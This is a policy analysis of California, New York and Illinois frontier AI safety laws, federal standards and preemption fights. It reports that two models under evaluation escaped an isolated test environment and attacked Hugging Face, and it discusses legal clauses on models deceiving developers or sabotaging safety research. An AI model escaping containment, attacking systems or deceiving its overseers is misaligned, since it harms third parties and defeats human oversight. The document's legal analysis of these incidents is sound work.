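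### Where federal expertise enters the law

**Standards in the framework.** A large developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards", along with international standards and industry best practices, but it does not have to adopt any of them. A company could seemingly meet this requirement by explaining that it had looked at NIST's publications and found them too general to use. But if it promises to follow a federal document, that promise is enforceable because the company must comply with its own framework. For example, if a company commits to keeping the red-team records listed in AI 800-1, the institute's draft guide to misuse, the Attorney General could sue it for not keeping them, even though the guide is voluntary and unfinished. California would not have to approve the guide first. The company could also drop the promise later, as long as it published the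 change and a justification.

Section 22757.13(h) lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for incident reporting. The document must set standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Developers can then choose whether to use it. Because a state office makes the designation, the law avoids most of the problems with automatic adoption that led to Oklahoma's wage law being struck down.

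Each year, California's Department of Technology makes recommendations on SB 53's definitions, and the Legislature decides whether to accept them. The recommendations must align with definitions in federal law or regulations to the extent that this fits the act's purposes, but the department need only consider federal guidance. It must also aim for definitions that outsiders can verify, so it would have trouble adopting the classified threshold that federal agencies use under the June 2026 executive order.

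**Sharing reports.** Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. This lets federal specialists examine incidents that state officials cannot assess. The clause does not mention developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, although these could give federal testers early warning of what unreleased models can do. California also cannot require federal agencies to send anything back.

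Developers may redact their published documents to protect national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and SB 1047 would have made the same exception. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, though this clause adds little because the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect. The law preempts new rules on catastrophic risk by California's cities and counties. The Legislature thus accepted the argument against a patchwork of local rules, though it had resisted the same argument when companies made it about state laws.

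### How a voluntary federal document becomes enforceable

The dates and the federal document in this example are invented.

| Date | Event | Effect in California |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | A federal agency publishes voluntary guidance. It asks developers to report critical safety incidents to the agency within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. | None |
| June 1 | Cal OES adopts a regulation that designates the guidance. | Developers may choose to follow it instead of the state's reporting rules |
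| July 1 | A large developer declares to Cal OES that it will do so. | The federal deadlines now apply to this company |
| September 13, 9 a.m. | The developer discovers that it lost control of a model and that a person was injured. The danger has passed. | The 72 hours begin |
| September 16, 9 a.m. | The developer has not reported the incident. | The developer has violated SB 53 |
| September 20 | The developer reports to the federal agency. | The report is four days late |

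The federal agency cannot punish the developer, because the agency's guidance is voluntary. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, because section 22757.13(i) makes it a violation of state law for a developer to fail to meet the standards of the federal document it chose to follow. The developer is liable only because it chose the stricter federal deadline, since California's ordinary rule would have given it until September 28.

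A company might still choose the federal route because it could send one report to one office. The designated document does not have to require a report to California, so the state might never learn of the incident unless the federal agency passed the report on. California gains the help of a federal agency that may understand the incident better, but it risks losing information that SB 53 is meant to collect.

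The law also lets the developer revoke its declaration and does not set a notice period. If the developer had done so on September 15, the state's 15-day deadline would apparently have applied again, and a report on September 20 would have been on time. Cal OES would be wise to address this in its regulation, for instance by requiring a developer to finish reporting an incident under the rules in force when it discovered the incident.

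If a new administration withdrew the guidance on November 1, section 22757.13(j) would require Cal OES to revoke its designation because the document would no longer meet the conditions. Cal OES would also have to revoke the designation if the agency kept the guidance but extended the deadline to 60 days, which would no longer be equivalent to California's rule. The law sets no deadline for revocation, so the developer might still be following a withdrawn document for a while. After the revocation, the developer would again have to report to California within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours in an emergency.

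The federal withdrawal would therefore remove an option but leave no gap in the state's rules. This improves on SB 1047, under which weaker advice from the institute would have lowered the minimum for California's audit rules.

The option is narrow, though, because meeting the federal standard counts only as compliance with "this section", section 22757.13, which covers incident reporting. The developer in the example would still have to publish a framework and comply with it, issue transparency reports and send Cal OES its summaries of internal risks. Federal guidance on testing models for biological risks, however good, could become binding only through a company's own promise or a new state law.

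### The first year of enforcement

Cal OES set up a confidential online portal for the reports. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how to submit incidents and internal risk summaries but does not mention a federal alternative. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have designated any federal document. It may have had nothing suitable to choose from, because the institute has concentrated on testing models and, more recently, on containing agents that misbehave, and this work does not amount to a reporting rule equivalent to California's.

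It is also unclear how many incidents companies have reported, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests and does not require Cal OES to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how laws like SB 53 would affect companies' practices or actual harm.

The first public accusation came that month, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group read the company's framework as requiring such models to have special safeguards against dangers like an AI deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong and that the safeguards were needed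 only in narrower circumstances, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

The dispute exposes a weakness in holding companies to their own plans. A company that writes vaguely has more room to argue that it complied, which gives it less reason to write clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already noted that it was legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. The law does not authorize any state office to interpret a framework before a dispute or to reject an unclear one. A court could settle the meaning, but only if the Attorney General brought a case.

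#### The attack on Hugging Face

A more serious test came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that the models did no serious damage.

Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the attack, which Wiener considered a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack counts under the clause on catastrophic risk only if that risk materializes and causes harm. Another clause requires no harm, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test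 designed to provoke this behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model can escape through a technical flaw without deceiving anyone.

A company can thus lose control of a model that breaks into another company's systems and have no duty to report it, partly because the 2025 amendment limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. California may still have learned something from OpenAI's confidential summaries, which must cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the company uses internally.

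A case could also rest on the duty of developers to follow their own frameworks. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, told Fortune (2026) that an unreleased model involved in the attack appeared to have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The framework requires specific safeguards before development of such a model can continue. If Calvin was right and the safeguards were missing, OpenAI may have violated SB 53 even though it had no incident to report. But OpenAI wrote the definition of "critical" and is the first to judge whether a model meets it.

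#### A lawsuit under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. When it announced the investigation, the California Department of Justice (2026) said that he and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general had recently urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleged that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests and described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

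CBS News reports that California's suit against OpenAI is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) adds that the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers and the public. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53, and no penalty under that law seems to have been made public.

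The older laws have practical advantages for the state. They apply regardless of how a company worded its framework, and they allow a court to order a company to change its conduct, whereas under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek only a fine. They might also remain in force if Congress preempted only state rules written specifically for AI. But developers are less certain in advance about what these laws require of them, and that uncertainty was one of the industry's main complaints about SB 1047.

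The case also bears on the argument that states lack the expertise for this work. Bonta's office began building its own expertise in early 2026 through an AI oversight program, which he described in a Reuters interview reported by Mediafax (2026). The lawsuit concerns whether a company secured and monitored its tests, which state lawyers can investigate without classified knowledge of weapons. It would be much harder for them to prove that a model gave dangerous help with a pathogen.

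### Frameworks that comply but promise little

A developer can weaken its safety framework without violating SB 53. It must publish and justify any material change, but it does not have to list what it changed. To measure how much this matters, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every available public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. For each material change, it checked whether the company's own explanation would tell a reader that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

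Companies failed to clearly identify 64% of the traced changes to their commitments. Under a more lenient standard, which accepted a mention of the general type of commitment, the figure was 30%. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

These figures do not measure violations of SB 53, because many of the revisions came before the law took effect. The classification also involved judgment. An AI system did the first round, and Zhu, who had designed the categories, reviewed about a third of the results individually. His corrections mostly reduced the number of changes classified as completely undisclosed, so his review does not seem to have inflated the lenient figure.

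One of Zhu's examples is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which was written with SB 53 in mind. It went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, each described in a list of changes. But the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its portal, so readers could not check the list against them. Zhu recommends that the law require developers to identify each change. California could adopt this requirement without technical knowledge of AI or federal help.

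In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), the Midas Project objects that companies write the "largely inadequate" standards by which others judge them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The best defense of SB 53 is that it was a first step for a field that was changing too fast for detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes this argument for mandatory transparency. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues also value the law because it produces evidence for later policies, but they think California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents.

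This defense works better for publicly released models than for reportable incidents, because in its first year SB 53 did not require developers to report the most informative incident. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it may miss some powerful ones, as Anthropic warned in its endorsement.

### From borrowing standards to writing them

OpenAI changed its position after the attack. In August 2026 it said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). A year earlier it had wanted federal agreements to replace the state's requirements.

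In September, Newsom signed two laws that restore part of what SB 53 had lost. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) quotes his call for the federal government to "step forward with robust, national regulations". On September 18, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require independent verification of developers' frameworks, widen incident reporting and ensure that companies could shut down a dangerous model. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas were in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

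The agencies' recommendations came out on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing of them throughout training, development and deployment. California could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

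Unlike the plan in Anthropic's 2024 letter, this one would have California write the standards itself instead of waiting for federal guidance that it could turn into rules. The state would need the kind of expertise that OpenAI had wanted to keep in Washington. It has gained a little already. Rob Reich of Stanford, one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, is a former senior adviser to the federal AI Safety Institute, and Cal OES now employs someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*. But two people cannot set and update standards for testing biological and cyber risks, so California would have to hire more specialists, rely on the new independent assessors, or persuade the federal institute to help. The Legislature would also have to pass the recommendations, and Newsom has raised the possibility of a special session on AI safety.

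## The New York and Illinois laws and the limits of state expertise

New York and Illinois, like California, have passed frontier AI laws and will need specialists to supervise AI developers. New York gave a financial regulator the power to write detailed rules, while Illinois relies on private auditors whom the AI companies will choose and pay. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so neither state has an enforcement record yet. For now, any judgment of whether the states can do this work has to rest on the laws' design and the same agencies' record in other fields.

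### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced most of the original text with provisions modeled on California's SB 53.

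The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk as SB 53. It also imposes largely the same duties. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and send the state regular summaries of internal risks, and all frontier developers must report on new models and critical safety incidents.

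New York is stricter than California in several ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. The developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each required subject, which might give the Attorney General a case against a company that publishes only generalities. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. But the final text lacks the whistleblower protections that California and Illinois provide.

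New York's law sets a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 but copies its narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI might not have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face under that law either.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. This is registration rather than safety licensing, because state officials do not have to approve the model.

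#### The office that will enforce it

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, is responsible for the RAISE Act. The department regulates banks and insurers. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act gives its regulator broad power to make rules. DIGIT may adopt rules "as needed" and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more than the act requires.

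DIGIT could use this power to specify how much detail a framework needs, or to make companies submit their frameworks directly to the state. It could perhaps also require reports of dangerous incidents that injured nobody; California would probably have to amend its statute to do the same. But the power mainly concerns information. The act does not expressly let DIGIT set a maximum level of risk or block a release, and its main penalties are for missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and a company's failure to follow its own framework. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Hochul is considering an extension that would require emergency shutdown mechanisms.

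The office is starting with few staff. In September 2026, little more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that he was DIGIT's first full-time hire. Department staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act, and the state said more full-time employees would follow. New York does not appear to have published a staffing target. Funding should be less of an obstacle because the act makes large developers share the full cost of administering it.

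Like California's Office of Emergency Services, DIGIT can designate a federal document for incident reporting. New York also requires a developer that reports under the federal standard to send DIGIT a copy at the same time, a requirement missing from California's law.

### Illinois's annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes the act as part of a push for states to build a national framework in place of federal regulation. Large developers must register with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security from January 1, 2027, and publish a framework from January 1, 2028. The incident deadlines and maximum penalties match New York's.

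The main addition is a yearly outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the law the first in the country to require one of large AI developers. Under the enacted text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an audit works as follows:

1. Each year from 2028, a large developer hires an outside firm that has experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety.
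2. The firm gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The developer may impose security measures, such as making auditors read documents on its premises or restricting their notes.
3. The firm judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. It describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.
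4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

The developer pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result.

The audit covers only whether a company complied with its own framework. If the framework promises to test each new model for biological risks, the auditor can check whether the company ran the tests. But an auditor who thinks the tests are too weak has no clear duty to report that if the company ran them as promised. State officials may see only the redacted report, so they could have trouble telling whether the auditor missed something. The first audits will come after August 2027, the end of the period in which Anthropic had thought serious misuse might become possible.

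The law does not explicitly authorize any Illinois agency to write rules. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", but the legislature did not say who decides what these phrases mean for an AI company. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified firms at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

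Illinois goes further than the other two states in accepting federal standards. A developer that follows a designated federal document can be treated as complying with the whole act, not just its incident reporting rules. But the federal document must meet more conditions. It must require independent audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires, and it must be intended to address catastrophic risks in an equivalent way. No federal document seems to meet these conditions yet.

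| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties** | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration | Similar to New York, plus yearly audits |
| **Regulator** | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
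| **Rulemaking** | No broad power | Broad power, mainly useful for disclosure | None stated |
| **Required outside audits** | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| **Federal standards that can replace state ones** | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting only, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal standard includes equivalent audits |

In all three states, the Attorney General brings the lawsuits for violations of these duties.

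### The case for building federal capacity

The most careful argument that states cannot do this work alone comes from Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, who supports regulating frontier models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), published in July, he argued in five steps:

1. AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
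2. If it does, the country may need serious regulation.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do the regulating. It has far more expertise and money for complex regulation than any state. It is also the only body, constitutionally and in practice, that the country can realistically trust with very complex, high-stakes national security work.
4. An agency cannot build the necessary expertise in days or even months.
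5. The federal government should therefore start building it as soon as possible.

The third step is the most open to dispute. It is convincing for judgments that depend on classified knowledge of weapons, but less so for the work the state laws now require, which is mostly collecting documents and checking whether companies did what they said. Bullock's argument is about the heavier regulation that might come later.

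The federal government as a whole has enormous capacity, but its small AI institute does not, so the claim about resources also needs qualifying. Bullock wants Congress to fix this gap, so it does not refute his argument. But a state official comparing the two levels of government today should compare DIGIT with the institute as it is, including its ability to call on the National Security Agency for classified work.

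Bullock thinks federal agencies have a particular advantage in writing rules, since departments such as Commerce have run complicated programs for decades. He cites xAI as an example of what a state law without such rules allows. In his view, the company satisfied SB 53 with a brief framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. He acknowledges that New York's rulemaking power could help in theory. But he doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could, partly because of constitutional limits he does not specify.

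### Lenient auditors

Illinois is Bullock's main example of insufficient state capacity. He expects auditors to compete for business by causing AI companies as little trouble as possible. If an auditor finds ten problems and a rival is known for finding two, the company can hire the rival the next year. Without detailed rules, he argues, only the possibility of a lawsuit after a disaster would discourage companies from choosing an auditor that gives them little scrutiny.

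Illinois's ban on payments that depend on the audit's result does not solve this, because the company still decides whom to hire next. The small market could make the problem worse, since only a few companies have trained a frontier model and earn over $500 million a year, and an auditor that loses one of them may lose much of its business. The expected shortage of qualified auditors might ease the problem for a few years, since a company could find it hard to replace a strict one. Publishing the reports also helps a little, because outside researchers can compare them and may notice if an auditor never finds anything wrong.

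These safeguards seem too weak to rely on, and Bullock is probably right that audits need more detailed rules. Someone has to decide which records an auditor must examine, what makes an auditing firm competent and when it should lose the right to audit. The federal draft he prefers would have an agency license auditors and write such rules.

This work does not necessarily require a federal agency. New York's legislature gave its agency explicit rulemaking power, while Illinois's chose not to. A state can add that power by amending its law, which is much easier than acquiring years of experience. Bullock replies, in effect, that Illinois could not use the power well because its government has only a fraction of the federal capacity for complicated interstate regulation. That may be true of rules on how to test a model for biological risks. But rules on auditors' independence and record-keeping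 require knowledge of auditing more than of AI. Illinois could borrow some of them from California's new law on AI auditors and from the lists of records in the federal institute's draft guide on misuse.

### What states can already do

New York has the strongest reply to Bullock. Its Department of Financial Services has regulated cybersecurity at financial companies for almost a decade, and it finished phasing in stricter rules in November 2025. Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting head, gave legislators another example in her testimony to the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (2026). In four years running the division that supervises virtual currency companies, she tripled the team responsible. The department issued 11 guidance documents and collected over $200 million through enforcement in that time. Asrow had reason to present her department favorably at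 a budget hearing, and she did not give the team's size. Even so, her account is evidence that a state agency can build expertise in a technical industry, though it took years, as Bullock would predict.

Some of this experience should carry over to AI. A framework under the RAISE Act must explain how a company protects its model weights, responds to incidents and ensures that staff follow its procedures, and a bank's cybersecurity examiner asks similar questions. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that the department has also told the banks and insurers it already supervises that powerful new models may require them to update their cyber risk assessments.

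Experience with banks is much less useful for judging whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. The department also has less power over AI developers than over virtual currency firms, which need a license from it. That requirement gives officials leverage when they ask for changes. An AI developer only has to file its disclosure statement, pay its share of the costs and meet the act's duties.

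New York plans to fill part of the gap with outside experts. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new center at Binghamton University, a state institution, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The center has $55 million in donations and capital, more than three times the federal institute's 2026 funding, although the money may have to last several years. It could give DIGIT technical advice that does not come from the companies, but neither the act nor the center gives New York a right to classified information about weapons. The state's Attorney General also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

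States can also share what they learn. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), Keshav Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. He is especially concerned about models that companies use internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. The RAISE Act would allow such an exchange, since DIGIT may send other government bodies incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use. Illinois's narrower clause mentions only incident reports and lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as recipients, so it is unclear whether Illinois could send those reports to New York.

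Cooperation is easier because the three laws use nearly the same definitions. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes that the states have created "essentially a national framework" (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Sharing reports would let each state spot problems it might miss alone, and one specialist could advise several states. But sharing reports would not help with an incident that none of the three laws requires a company to report.

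Defenders of the states can also point to the federal draft. Bullock writes that parts of its transparency section come almost word for word from SB 53, and the Future of Privacy Forum likewise found that it closely follows the state laws. The two House members who wrote the draft did make changes, such as dropping the requirement that some kinds of incident cause actual harm before a company must report them. State legislators had thus given Congress a starting point that was tested in the sense that companies were already complying with SB 53. This is good evidence that states can design disclosure rules, but weaker evidence that they can run a demanding technical program, which is the ability Bullock doubts.

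### Adding federal law or displacing state law

Bullock's five steps support building federal capacity, but they do not imply that states should stop regulating. That conclusion would also require the premise that state laws get in the way of the federal work.

State laws could take up scarce experts or burden companies with conflicting demands. So far there is little sign of either. DIGIT had made one full-time hire by late September, and Illinois leaves its most technical work to private firms. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. Both problems would grow if each state required its own technical tests, for instance for biological risks, and a single federal test would then be clearly better.

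The fourth step is a reason to keep state laws for now. If a capable federal regulator takes years to build, a law that displaced state rules immediately would leave the country relying on an agency that was not yet fully staffed. Bullock also concedes that the Commerce Department might not prioritize the work, given Secretary Lutnick's skepticism about AI safety. He thinks a federal statute would still be worth having, because officials could use its powers once they took the risks more seriously. That is a sensible reason to pass the statute, but state laws would matter even more until officials used those powers.

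To avoid duplication without leaving a gap, Illinois would let companies follow federal rules instead of its own act once those rules were strong enough, but would make them return to the state's requirements if Washington weakened the federal rules. The test is demanding, and Illinois might well decide that the federal draft's 15-day limit for reporting most incidents is not equivalent to its own 72-hour limit, even though the draft's audit rules are stricter.

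Bullock does not think the need for federal capacity justifies broadly displacing state law. He would accept a federal law that replaced only the state rules on catastrophic risk with strong federal versions of the same rules, which he calls "a very reasonable compromise". But he thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good, because it would also block other state laws on AI development, including stronger ones that states might pass between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become clearer. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he fears the country could be left with 2026 rules long after they become inadequate.

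Some displacement of state law may also be needed to win votes for a federal regulator from members of Congress who want to limit state AI laws. Whether that is a good trade depends on how strong the federal rules are and how many state laws they replace. This reason to compromise would hold even if the states had all the experts they needed.

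## The December 2025 executive order and the lawsuits against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, without waiting for Congress to displace state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directs federal agencies to challenge those laws in court, withhold money from states that pass them, and look for existing federal powers that could override them. A year later, the administration does not appear to have won a court ruling against any state AI law. Its main target was a Colorado law about discrimination and consumer decisions, not catastrophic risk.

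### What the order directs agencies to do

The text of the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the government to a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and gives agencies these tasks:

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy | January 10, 2026 | Created in January, merged into a broader task force in October |
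| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Apparently not published |
| Commerce Department | Keep certain leftover broadband money from states with listed laws, as far as federal law allows | March 11 | No rule on AI laws as of late September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs" | March 11 | Proposed statement in July |
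| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Begin considering a federal disclosure standard for AI that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Apparently not yet due |

All agencies must also consider whether they can withhold discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states agree not to enforce them.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) compares the order with a draft that had leaked the month before. The draft also criticized SB 53 and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The final version contains neither passage, but Bullock still thought the administration would probably target SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

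The order could be used against SB 53. The Commerce Department's list of state laws must include those that may force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, and SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. An FCC disclosure standard would compete with SB 53 even more directly.

The order told White House advisers to prepare a legislative proposal for Congress that exempts state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and a state's own purchases and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the Justice Department could still sue over a child safety law. The order has no exception for laws against catastrophic risks.

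### Missed deadlines and pressure on Utah

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce did not publish its list of state laws by March. The delay has held up other parts of the order, because the FCC does not have to act until the list appears, and the broadband condition applies only to states whose laws are on it.

About $21 billion is at stake in the broadband program. In September 2026 the administration let states spend some of it on new construction. Later guidance would cover other uses and would have to identify the states that lose money over their AI laws, according to *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). At the end of September, a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for that guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

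The Justice Department merged its litigation unit into a new Super Intelligence Task Force in October. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes a task force that focuses mainly on foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI. The task force also coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on AI, so it could still sue states, but this is no longer the unit's only job.

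The administration has also applied informal pressure. In February 2026 the White House sent a memo opposing Utah's HB 286, a bill sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents to the state. The memo called the bill "unfixable" but gave no legal reasons, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026). Given this opposition, the order's omission of SB 53 is poor evidence that the White House accepts frontier safety laws.

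Even so, nobody appears to have sued by early December 2026 over SB 53 or over the New York and Illinois laws, which do not take effect until January.

### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. It did not regulate the help a model could give someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

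Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, before the state's AI law took effect. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection. On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

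The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument would not work against SB 53, because SB 53 does not regulate how AI systems treat different groups.

No judge has ruled on these claims. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the two sides jointly asked for a pause. The court agreed on April 27. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That's Not Enough* explains that the court did so because Colorado was likely to replace the law, not because xAI had shown it to be unconstitutional.

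Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes a narrower law focused on notice and consumers' rights. From January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system will be involved in such a decision. If the decision goes against the consumer, the company must explain it within 30 days, and the consumer can ask for human review.

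The federal pressure may have helped bring about this change, but Colorado politicians had been trying to revise the law since well before Trump signed the order. Polis called a special session about it in August 2025.

The lawsuit could also resume. Colorado adopted final rules in late November, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block the new law. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August the Justice Department backed xAI in a different case, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. That law does not address catastrophic risk either.

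### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that, under the FTC's theory, a company may deceive consumers if it deliberately steers an AI system's outputs away from what they reasonably expect. A state law that requires this would conflict with the federal ban on deception. For example, if a state makes a developer adjust a model's predictions of which loan applicants will default to reduce disparities between groups, the FTC could argue that the adjusted predictions mislead the lender.

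The FTC named Colorado's original law as an example, and a Mondaq article describes the statement as a threat to the law's replacement too. But the statement would be guidance, so it could not preempt a state law by itself. A company could cite it in court, and a judge would have to decide whether the FTC's theory was right.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the FTC cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place. EPIC (2026), a privacy research and advocacy group, added that the FTC had not shown how a company deceives anyone by obeying such a law. Before the FTC acted, Bullock had argued that even an untrue output is not necessarily deceptive if the company tells consumers enough about it. He knew of no case in which the FTC had used its power over deception to preempt a state consumer protection or civil rights law.

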